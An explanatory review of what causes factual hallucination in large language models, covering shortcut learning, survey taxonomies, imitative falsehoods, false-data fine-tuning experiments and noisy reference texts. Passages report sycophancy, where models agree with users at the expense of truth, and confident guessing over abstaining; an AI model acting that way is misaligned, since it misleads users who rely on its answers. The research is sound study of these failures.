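# Causes of factual hallucination in large language models, and the place of knowledge shortcuts among them

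## What a factual hallucination is and what could cause one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their output is almost always fluent but not always true. Researchers call a fluent statement a *factual hallucination* when it contradicts facts about the world or has no basis in them.

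Newer models make fewer of these errors but still make some. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered with a statistical term, Claude with an investment fund, and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot said that it did not know.

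Factual hallucination has no single accepted explanation. Some researchers blame false statements in the text that models learn from. Others point to facts that are too rare to learn, or to scoring systems that reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Another proposal is that a model trained only on true sentences can still answer a question wrongly, because it relies on a statistical association that usually leads to the right answer but fails in that case.

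### Factual and faithfulness hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any claim the source document did not support, even a true one. It came to mean a false statement about the world only as models began answering open questions, with no source document to check the answers against.

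Both senses are still in use, and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives them separate names. A *factual hallucination* ("factuality hallucination" in the survey) conflicts with facts about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A *faithfulness hallucination* departs from the text or instruction that the user supplied, even if that text is itself wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa".

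A model's output can be true of the world but unfaithful to the text it was given. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then has to say where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. They conclude that every definition of hallucination compares the output with some reference, and that the definitions differ in which reference they use. For factual hallucination, the reference is the world.

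Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose using the word only for wrong answers given without warning, and counting "I don't know" and hedged guesses separately. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, but 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty.

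The distinction matters in practice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% and abstained on 52%. Abstention is not hallucination on any of these definitions. Whether a wrong answer must also be confident to count as a hallucination is less settled. For studying causes, it is more useful to measure confidence in each error than to build it into the definition.

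### From training text to an answer

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Most chatbots pick by *sampling*, a random draw weighted by these probabilities, because always taking the most likely token tends to produce poor prose.

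A setting called temperature controls how random the draw of each token is. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" a model gives Riyadh 90% and Jeddah 10%. At temperature 1, one answer in ten is wrong. At temperature 2, the split becomes 75 to 25. If the system always takes the most likely token, the error disappears. But if the model gave Jeddah 60%, always taking the most likely token would produce the error every time. So a false answer can come from an unlucky draw or from the model giving that answer the highest probability, and only the second case requires looking for the cause in training.

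Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, so the model learns what people are likely to write, and learns facts only to the extent that they help it predict text. *Fine-tuning* then uses a smaller set of examples, often questions with answers. Developers usually follow it with further training on human ratings of the model's replies. Huang and colleagues note that conventional fine-tuning makes the model complete every response, which gives it little practice in declining to answer.

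A model's *parametric knowledge* is the set of facts it can produce from its weights, without looking anything up. Researchers cannot inspect these facts as a list of entries, so they have to infer them, mostly from the model's answers. This accounts for much of the difficulty in explaining hallucinations.

### Shortcut learning

The idea that a system trained on correct data can still go wrong predates chatbots. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of neural networks, which include language models, under the term *shortcut learning*. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from it, whereas the intended rule works on both.

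Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. Testing the network on new pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned, since all three give the same answers. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

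Every label in that experiment was correct, but the training data did not determine which rule the designers had in mind, and more pictures of the same kind would have repeated the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large real-world datasets contain many such regularities, and that enlarging the datasets does not remove them. The shortcut also depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken it.

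Du, He and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, which reviews the evidence from text tasks. In one task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Models tended to answer "contradiction" whenever a word like "never" or "no" appeared. Reading-comprehension models matched words between question and passage, or learned that the answer usually sat in a particular sentence. BERT, a widely used model of that period, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on test sets that lacked the patterns of its training data.

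Du and colleagues dealt mainly with models of under a billion weights, fine-tuned for one task at a time, which are small and narrow by present standards. Their short discussion of GPT-3, which has up to 175 billion weights, is more relevant here. One of the biases they list is a preference for answers that are common in the pretraining text. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, have since surveyed shortcuts in large models that work from examples in the prompt.

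In most of the tasks that Du and colleagues reviewed, the model could work out the answer from the text it was given. But no rule leads from "Saudi Arabia" to "Riyadh", so the intended solution to a question about a capital is recall. A *knowledge shortcut* would be to answer from something else in the training text, such as *co-occurrence* (how often two names appear together) or the closeness of two words, instead of from the fact asked for. GPT-3's preference for common answers makes this plausible but does not establish it, because the tests behind that finding were text classification and information extraction.

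### Five families of proposed cause

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists nine causes that other researchers have proposed, drawing largely on an earlier survey. Longer lists exist. For explaining factual errors, most of the proposed causes fall into five families.

A model's training text may contain false claims that people often make. A model that imitates this text will then repeat them, and researchers call these repeated claims *imitative falsehoods*.

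The fact may be absent from the training text, perhaps because it is newer than the model, or it may appear too rarely for the model to retain it. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts *long-tail facts*. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that traces phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, to the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene.

A model may answer from a misleading association even when its training text is true and contains the fact. Knowledge shortcuts can cause this kind of error, as can *spurious correlations*, which are statistical links in the data that do not determine the answer, such as the link between a surname and a birthplace.

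Training and evaluation may reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Finally, the fault may arise while the model is generating text. Random sampling can select an improbable token. Once a wrong token is in the text, the model bases its later predictions partly on it, so one error can lead to several more.

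More than one of these explanations can apply to the same hallucination. A reward for guessing would explain why a model names a city when it could have abstained, but not why it chooses Jeddah over Medina, which requires a cause from another family.

### Questions that tell the causes apart

We expect a different pattern of evidence for each family. The table gives the typical patterns, but real errors will often fit them only roughly.

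| Proposed cause | Was the correct fact in the training data? | Was the data true? | Can the model state the fact when asked another way? | Is it confident in the wrong answer? | What change should remove the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Perhaps, but outnumbered | No | Sometimes | Usually | Correcting the data |
| Missing or rare fact | No, or seldom | It can be | Rarely | Often not: answers vary | Supplying the fact, or abstaining |
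| True data misused | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Breaking the misleading association |
| Reward for guessing | Either | Either | Depends on the fact | In wording, at least | Scoring that penalises errors |
| Fault in generation | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes by repeating the question | No: answers vary | Less random sampling, or a fresh start |

Researchers can search the training text to check whether it contained the correct fact and whether what it said was true. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched large public collections this way and found no single cause of hallucination. When models gave US senators the wrong universities, the right ones were often in the text. When models recommended software packages that do not exist, the invented names were often in the text too. Outsiders cannot repeat these searches for most leading models because the developers do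 not release their training data. Ravichander and colleagues also put false statements and true statements taken out of context in the same class, although the difference matters for the shortcut account.

Researchers test whether a model has learned a fact by rewording the question, because finding the fact in the training text does not show that the model learned it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in which the model lacks the answer from errors it makes despite having the answer, and finds the latter to be common across models and datasets. How common they appear depends heavily on the test. Kim and colleagues treat a fact as accessible if any one rewording, change of instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. About ten rewordings were enough for stable results, but the test is easy to pass.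 Among the questions that passed, the median share of rewordings answered correctly was only 17% for one model and 13% for another, and a lucky guess would also pass where few answers are possible. A fact that fails the test may still be accessible, since an eleventh or a hundredth rewording might succeed.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, two of which gave the object of the fact and asked for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded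 but could not recall directly. Developers favour Wikipedia in pretraining, so encoding rates are probably lower for more obscure facts. Still, the results weaken the case for quickly inferring from a wrong answer that the model lacks the fact. A model could fail every rewording that Kim and colleagues tried and still produce the fact when it sees the original passage.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways: by the wording of the answer, by the probability the model assigned to it, and by *self-consistency*, which is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. These measures can disagree. For example, a model may give three different answers on three attempts without hedging, so its wording is confident even though its low self-consistency suggests it is close to guessing. A missing fact would tend to produce that pattern, whereas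 a strong misleading association should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The most direct evidence about a cause comes from making a specific change and seeing whether the error goes away. Giving the model a document that contains the answer may correct an error from any of the five families, so a correction reveals little about the cause. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether rewording the question would be enough. Researchers can test a cause more precisely by training a model on data in which they control the suspected association and hold everything else fixed, including how often the correct fact appears. Such experiments are feasible mainly with small models or invented facts, so it is unclear how far their results apply to commercial chatbots. The sections below examine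 nine cases, and for several of them the evidence doesn't answer all five questions.

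## How surveys have classified the causes

Most surveys of hallucination sort its causes by whether they arise in the data, in training, or at *inference*, when the finished model generates an answer. An answer that rests on a misleading association involves all three. Surveys have therefore put knowledge shortcuts in different categories, and some have no category for them.

### Knowledge shortcuts in two versions of one survey

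The survey by Huang and colleagues exists in two main versions. In the first, from November 2023, they divided the data-related causes into flawed sources and poor use of the data. Poor use covered knowledge shortcuts and recall failures, in which the training text contains the fact but the model does not produce it. They gave three signs of a shortcut, each from a different study: the model relies on words that are close together in the pretraining text (Shaobo Li and others, 2022), on words that often co-occur (Kang and Choi, 2023), or on the number of relevant documents (Kandpal and others, 2023). As an example, they said a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada if the two names often appear together.

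Document count doesn't really belong with the other two signs. If a model does better on facts that appear in many documents, it may simply have learned those facts better. Co-occurrence can make a model favour a particular wrong answer, such as Toronto, but a shortage of documents doesn't determine which wrong answer it will give.

Huang and colleagues reorganised the scheme in their revision of November 2024.

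| Proposed cause | First version (November 2023) | Revision (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims and social biases | Data: misinformation and biases | Data: misinformation and biases |
| Outdated facts | Data: knowledge boundary | Data: knowledge boundary |
| Rare facts | Data: poor use, as a recall failure | Data: knowledge boundary |
| Knowledge shortcuts | Data: poor use | No category |
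| Failure to combine several known facts | Data: poor use, as a recall failure | Inference: reasoning failure |
| Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks | Training: alignment | Data: poor alignment data; also Training: fine-tuning |
| Exposure bias | Training: pretraining | Training: pretraining |
| Sycophancy | Training: alignment | Training: human feedback |
| Random sampling | Inference | Inference |
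| Softmax bottleneck | Inference | Inference |

The revision keeps document count, but as evidence about rare facts, which suits it better. The new chapter on causes leaves out closeness and co-occurrence. The term "knowledge shortcut" is also missing from the revision's introduction, definitions and discussion of future research.

Huang and colleagues still give a very similar example under social biases, though. A model summarises a news item about a Dr. Kim and adds that the scientist comes from South Korea, which the item never mentions. They attribute this to training data that often links certain names to certain nationalities. The error is a faithfulness hallucination, and the added detail could be true, but the proposed mechanism is the same as for a knowledge shortcut.

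The revised chapter drops the category but cites no evidence against shortcuts, so the change does not refute the idea. Other researchers have continued to use the term, including in the KSHSeek paper (see the section on 9.11 and 9.9).

### Where later surveys put shortcuts

Alansari and Luqman divide the causes among six stages: data, model architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. They put shortcut learning under pretraining, but their examples are models that react to the word "not", to particular keywords or to variations in language. These are shortcuts in language tasks, like those that Du and colleagues reviewed, and none involves recalling a fact. The material closest to knowledge shortcuts, which matters most for factual errors, is under data and is not labelled as shortcut learning. There, they explain that models learn how often words appear together and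 so do well on common topics and badly on obscure ones.

Their evaluation stage is also a little odd as a cause of hallucination. They say that common automatic metrics miss false statements, but a metric that misses errors can cause them only if developers use it to choose or train models.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026) sort causes into model, data and context in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a framework written for a Canadian bank. They mention spurious correlations under the model's training and design, and warn that fine-tuning on a small, imperfect set of specialist examples can teach a model accidental patterns in that set. Their categories are meant to help a company choose a remedy. If a model gives an outdated interest rate, for example, they would supply it with current documents instead of retraining it.

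Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur list ten causes in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), and knowledge shortcuts are not among them. They come closest at the start of their section on data, where they write that models "internalize statistical correlations rather than grounded facts". This could serve as a rough definition of a knowledge shortcut, but they treat it as background to every fault in the data. They classify some specific associations under biased training data, such as the mention of ravioli and whiskey in models' replies to Arabic prompts.

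Lamba and colleagues usefully add a trigger for each cause. Biased data, for instance, produces a visible error when someone asks a culturally sensitive question. The same idea applies to shortcuts, which can go unnoticed until someone asks a question on which the association fails.

The term *procedural hallucination*, from *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), seems to fit a correct answer that the model reached by a shortcut. The paper defines a factual hallucination as a response containing at least one statement that is not true of the world. In a procedural hallucination, every statement is true, but the model got there by flawed reasoning or without support from its training data. The paper's formula is narrower and requires that no fact in the training data supports the answer. If the training data contained the right answer and the model reached it by a shortcut,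 the case fits the verbal definition but not the formula. The verbal definition is the better guide for studying causes, because a model that relies on an association will answer wrongly when the association fails.

Li and colleagues also separate the mathematical origins of hallucination from its empirical causes. Mathematical results can show that any model of a certain kind must make some errors, but they can't explain why a particular model put Dr. Kim in South Korea.

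### Why one error fits under data, training or inference

The Dr. Kim error could go under all three of the usual headings at once. It is a data problem because the training text often pairs the surname with Korea. It is a training problem because the pattern helps a model predict text. It is an inference problem because the model, while writing the summary, added a country that the news item did not give. Different training text, a different training objective, or a check of the summary against the news item might each have prevented the error.

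This happens within single surveys too. In their revision, Huang and colleagues discuss fine-tuning on new facts under both data and training, citing the same study by Gekhman and others each time. Lamba and colleagues acknowledge that their categories can overlap and that sorting a study into one of them takes judgement.

Classifying causes by stage mostly helps a developer decide where to intervene. It reveals little about the mechanism and groups quite different mechanisms together. Rare facts and shortcuts both depend on how often things appear in the training text, so both can go under "data". But more text about the Saudi capital could help a model whose training text barely included the fact, while it might not help a model that has learned to favour the wrong city if the new text mentions both cities equally often.

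### Causes that do not depend on which facts the data contains

Several of the proposed causes would apply even to a model with complete and accurate training data. Some of these causes have much stronger evidence than others.

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text that comes before it, a method called *teacher forcing*. When it writes an answer, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, which may contain mistakes that real text would not. *Exposure bias* is the effect of this mismatch. Another proposed cause is *snowballing*, in which a first false statement can lead to more. Surveys tend to discuss the two together, but snowballing can happen without the mismatch. A person who writes that Jeddah is the Saudi capital will probably also place the government ministries there, and a model that imitates human text well would do the same.

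Snowballing can explain why an answer with one false claim goes on to make more, but not why the first one occurred. As a hypothetical example, suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being false. The answer will contain 0.4 false claims on average. If the chance rises to 20% for every claim after the first false one, the average rises to about 1.0. The share of answers with at least one false claim stays at 33%, because the first error is as likely as before.

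There is little evidence that exposure bias itself causes factual errors. Huang and colleagues noted in the first version of their survey that few studies of remedies for exposure bias dealt directly with hallucination. The work they described to fill this gap was on machine translation, so it is mostly evidence about faithfulness.

Random sampling has better support, because researchers can change the temperature without changing anything else about the model. In their surveys, Huang and colleagues blame high temperatures, while Lamba and colleagues blame low temperatures and *greedy decoding* (always taking the most probable token). In Lamba and colleagues' example, a model writing a lawyer's biography gives the occupation as "doctor" because that is the most probable word, then bases the rest of the life story on it.

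Both can be right, because they describe different errors. In the earlier example where the model gives Jeddah 10%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces wrong answers to about 1%. If the model gives Jeddah 60% and Riyadh 40%, the same change increases wrong answers to 69%.

The same reasoning applies to the common remedy of asking a question several times and taking the majority answer. In Pesaranghader and Li's example, a question about a company's profit margin is run five times. Four runs give 18.5% and one gives 22%, so the vote removes the wrong answer. If most runs had given 22%, the vote would have selected it. Voting and lowering the temperature are therefore unlikely to fix the repeated errors expected from a strong knowledge shortcut.

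The *softmax bottleneck* is a limit on which probabilities a model can express. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, a vector h. Each token i in its vocabulary has a vector w_i of the same length. The model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results to get the token's score, h·w_i. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

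p(i) = exp(h·w_i) / Σ_j exp(h·w_j)

The vectors usually have a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens. The model therefore can't set all the probabilities independently. Suppose four words have vectors such that w_A + w_B = w_C + w_D. A familiar approximate example is "king" plus "woman" and "queen" plus "man". Then, whatever h is, the scores of A and B add up to the same total as those of C and D, which means that

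p(A) × p(B) = p(C) × p(D)

The model cannot make both A and B more probable than both C and D. For example, if a sentence could naturally continue with either "king" or "woman", then "queen" or "man" will be at least as probable as one of them, even if neither "queen" nor "man" makes sense there.

This limit is real but only weakly connected to factual hallucination. It matters most when several words would be good continuations, as Alansari and Luqman also point out. A question about a capital city has one right answer, and the limit illustrated above does not stop a model from ranking a single word first. Huang and colleagues infer a risk of hallucination from Chang and McCallum's finding that models struggle to rank several good words first, but that finding does not show that the bottleneck produces false statements.

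A model shows *sycophancy* when it agrees with the user at the expense of the truth. After fine-tuning, developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies. They train a preference model to predict which reply people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. If people like being agreed with, agreeing can raise the chatbot's score. Huang and colleagues report research by Sharma and others, who found that human raters and preference models both lean towards sycophantic replies over truthful ones. Combining the preferences of several people reduced the problem. Other researchers compared a model's internal activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic prompts, and found that subtracting the average difference could make its replies less sycophantic.

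Sycophancy has stronger causal support than exposure bias or the softmax bottleneck, because researchers have traced it to a particular training signal and weakened it by improving that signal. But it can explain an error only when the user has revealed an opinion or a hope, and a user who asks what PGGB stands for has revealed neither, so it doesn't explain the answer "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A preference for confident replies could explain why the chatbot answered at all. This preference, which Alansari and Luqman list as a separate effect of the same kind of training, belongs with the rewards for guessing.

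### What a survey can establish

A survey is good evidence of what researchers have proposed but poor evidence of how much each cause contributes, because the studies it collects use different models, questions and definitions of error. The number of papers on a cause doesn't measure its contribution either. Lamba and colleagues started with 157 articles and kept 30. They excluded 58 because the full text was unavailable, and they deliberately favoured influential and representative studies. This is a sensible way to map a field, but it does not produce a random sample of research or of hallucinations.

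Surveys also cite one another, which can make a claim look better supported than it is. Alansari and Luqman write that reading text only from left to right can cause hallucination, citing Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues wrote that it "potentially" increases the risk, citing a paper that introduced BatGPT, a model designed to use context from both directions. Three publications now make roughly the same claim, but the two surveys add no new evidence for it, and the original paper came from a team promoting its own alternative.

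To estimate what share of hallucinations each cause accounts for, researchers would have to take one sample of errors from one model and test each error for every proposed cause. Even then, the result would depend heavily on the questions. A test full of obscure birthdays would make missing facts look like the main cause, and a test full of popular myths would make it look like false training data.

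## Edison and the light bulb: false statements in the training data

Thomas Edison improved the design of the light bulb but was not its only inventor, although many people believe he invented it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model's training text often repeats this misconception, and the model then credits Edison with the invention.

The example is an illustration, not a measured result. Its wording weakens it slightly, because the user asks who "is credited with" the invention, and most people do credit Edison. The same answer to "Who invented the light bulb?" would be plainly misleading. The mechanism is still clear. If most people write "Edison", a model that gives "Edison" the highest probability has learned its task well. In the later cases, the fault lies mainly in what the model learned or failed to learn from its text, not in false claims in that text.

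The Edison answer is an imitative falsehood, a term that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced in *TruthfulQA*. They contrasted such falsehoods with errors in arithmetic. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it answered "14812" instead of 152,643. A larger model, which learns its training text better, should make fewer arithmetic errors but repeat popular myths more often.

### What TruthfulQA found

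Lin and colleagues tested this prediction by writing 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer was truthful by their standard if it avoided stating anything false, so "No comment" counted. The models used greedy decoding, which rules out unlucky sampling as the cause of the errors.

The best model was the largest GPT-3, given an instruction that encouraged truthful answers. Its answers were truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

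Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of openly available models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was "You smash a mirror," while the largest version's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

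The mirror example also suggests that small models score well because their answers say nothing useful. Lin and colleagues checked this with a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow vague answers. Larger models did worse there too, although no model did significantly better than random guessing.

The way they chose the questions could also have produced the trend. They tried many of them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which would lower that model's score. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to filter the questions, showed a similar trend. They also turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

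All of this is consistent with models imitating their training text, but the evidence is indirect. A falsehood counts as imitative only if that text makes it likely, and none of these tests measured how often the false claims appeared in it.

Some of the falsehoods can also arise without a false source. Lin and colleagues asked which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. People can write about those stories without believing that real machines obey the laws, but the model treated the fiction as a description of the world.

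The scores are for models from 2021 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues expected instructions and fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size alone. Their appendix adds results for newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. These systems did better but still scored far below humans. Scores from later models are harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may be in those models' training data.

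### When a false answer outvotes the true one

Training text that contains a myth usually contains the correction too. The model's answer depends on how common each version is and on whether the false statements give the same wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the relevant sentences are right and 60% are wrong. A model that copies these frequencies will rank Edison first if all the wrong sentences name him. If they instead name 20 different people equally often, each name gets only 3%, and the model will rank the right answer first.

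Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied whether training gives true statements an advantage beyond their frequency. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

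Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. Krestnikov points out that this favours the truth. If the error can take N forms, a model that merely copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N, so the correct answer wins without any preference for truth. He therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced:

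share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i))

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rule. The second score fell just below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights scored similarly, at about 55–57% and 49–51%. So training filtered out some of the random errors but none of the consistent ones.

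When the false rule was more common than the truth, models usually gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one. This happened in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Random errors did much less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, models still gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get if they simply copied the frequencies in the text.

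However, one false rule lost to the correct version even though it was consistent. The rule altered only the first multiplication in a calculation, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result.

A popular myth resembles the consistent rule, since most people who are wrong about the light bulb make the same mistake. But a model can partly work out the solution to a math problem from other problems of the same type, while it can't work out who made the first light bulb. The advantage of correct answers over random errors may therefore be smaller for facts, or absent. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models showed no preference for the real version. Random swaps gave no usable result, because there were too many possible wrong versions to add up.

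### Adding false text to a trained model

Krestnikov's models were trained only on the mixed text, whereas a commercial chatbot has already been trained on a great deal of other text when it is trained on a false claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 48 billion weights, further on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the same models in the same way on the true capitals.

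After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, the models preferred the false capital to the true one on 95.8–100% of direct questions. The effect was weaker with 500 statements, where two of the smaller models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

The true capitals had not disappeared from the models, however, and the error that looked complete under direct questioning was only partial when the question took another form. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to turn seven answers into a choice among eight cities. This procedure picked the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than after truthful training. The rate is low partly because the rule can correct one wrong answer in seven. But even on a single question that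 separated the two capitals, the smallest model leaned towards the false one on only 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% after truthful training.

A thousand repetitions per country is a lot, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The researchers trained a model on these posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

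They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The model trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false claims. The number of answers with the false claim varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 to 8 of 12.

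Models also sometimes stopped giving the figure of 183 but still described the arson arrests. In a further test, the misleading wording led models to make the arrest claim even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. Checking only for the inflated number would have missed the arrest claim in both cases.

The comparison changed only the posts, so it is good evidence that false text causes false answers. It is weaker evidence about how much false text a model can tolerate in pretraining. A 1.76% share in a short final stage of training is very different from the same share spread through trillions of tokens, where a claim also competes with other accounts of the same event.

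### Reference texts that say more than their source

Training data can also teach a model to invent details even when every sentence in the data is true. In summarisation, developers train a model on pairs of articles and summaries. In *data-to-text generation*, they use pairs of records and descriptions, such as a table of facts about a restaurant and a sentence advertising it. The article or record is called the source, and the human-written summary or description is called the reference. *Source-reference divergence* means that the reference contains information the source lacks, or leaves out information the source contains.

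*An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions. The reference description includes the claim that the restaurant "is reasonably priced", although the source record gives no price. The restaurant may well be cheap, but a model trained on many such pairs learns to add plausible details of its own. These additions are faithfulness hallucinations, and they are also factual hallucinations when the details are false.

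Such references are common, often because of how researchers collect the data. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) reports that 62% of the references in WikiBio, a set of biographical tables and descriptions, contain information that is not in the tables. According to *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), XSum, a widely used set of news summaries, uses each article's opening sentence as its summary. An opening sentence often states facts that the rest of the article does not repeat.

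Removing the faulty pairs can help considerably. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, had people correct a summariser's errors. They then searched for training examples that made the errors more probable and the corrected versions less probable. After they removed these examples and retrained the model on *New York Times* articles, it invented 70% fewer names. The best rival method for finding bad examples reduced invented names by only 20%, so the benefit depends heavily on finding the right examples to remove.

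*Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports a larger figure. Dušek and colleagues corrected the restaurant records in E2E to match the descriptions, and one system's error rate fell by 97%, from 4.27% to 0.12%. That rate counts added, missing and wrong details together, and nearly all of the errors were missing details. The rate of added details barely moved, from 0.14% to 0.10%, and in a second system it rose. When they cleaned only the added details from the training data, the first system's overall error rate fell only to 3.09%. The study is good evidence that clean data makes output more accurate, but it reveals little about invented facts.

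### Duplicated text

Web pages contain text copied from one another, so a training set may include the same passage thousands of times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence from a wedding website more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. They used one method to delete repeated strings of at least 50 tokens and another to delete nearly identical documents.

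They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and generated text from it without prompts. In the model trained on the original data, 1.9% of the generated tokens belonged to long passages copied from the training text. Removing similar documents cut this to 0.19%, and removing repeated strings instead cut it to 0.14%. The models trained on the reduced data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

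Lee and colleagues did not measure factual errors, so the link to hallucination is an inference. Huang and colleagues draw it using the example of a user who asks for red fruits other than apples. The model responds with a list that appears many times in its training text and begins with red apples. This example is also invented, and it shows a faithfulness error rather than a factual one, since red apples are red fruits.

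Duplication could cause factual errors by making a false claim more common in the training data than the true one. In Krestnikov's experiment, a modest majority was enough for a consistent falsehood to prevail over the truth. But copies of a true statement would have the opposite effect, and removing them might make the fact harder to recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model must memorise facts to answer questions without looking anything up.

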